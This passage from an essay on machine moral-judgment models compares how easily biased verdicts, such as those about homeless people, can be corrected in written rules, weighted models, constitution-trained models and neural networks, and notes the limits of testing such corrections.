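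Developers have since replaced those models, so the result does not show how current ones behave, but it illustrates how a correction can pass an inadequate test. The statements about human rights that Jiang and colleagues used to compare Delphi with Delphi+ all name the group, as in "homeless people have the right to own property". A network could mark every one of them as correct and still label it acceptable for a café to turn away a man with a sleeping bag and a dirty coat. To check for this, its developers would need pairs of cases that describe homelessness without using the word, including some they had not used to choose the new training data.

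### Amending a written principle

Anyone with authority over a written rule such as "A business may turn away homeless customers" can delete it, and everyone can see the deletion. If a computer applies the rules, its verdicts change immediately, and only in cases where the deleted rule made a difference. The 22-weight model of Moral Machine decisions is nearly as easy to correct. Giving criminals the same weight as ordinary men would raise a side's value by a fixed, known amount for each criminal on it. Goel and colleagues could only suggest where someone might make a comparable change to their network.

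People do not always follow an amended text. EU law has prohibited racial discrimination in employment and services for more than two decades, yet Talat and colleagues note that discrimination against Roma persists in much of Europe. A model trained on a written principle may not follow an amendment either. Del Pinal and colleagues' models learned only from replies that fitted a constitution, so amending it would not change their behavior until someone produced new replies and retrained them.

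An implicit principle is therefore much harder to correct than a written rule that a computer applies. The developers have to translate the amendment into hundreds or thousands of cases, guess which cases the old principle affected, and check verdicts they never meant to change. The network may still be easier to correct than the prejudiced annotators. Nobody can quickly retrain a few hundred annotators, and people who have just taken a course on prejudice know which answers are expected, so their answers may not show whether their views have changed. The developers can install a retrained network everywhere at once and rerun all 10,000 old cases to see which verdicts changed.
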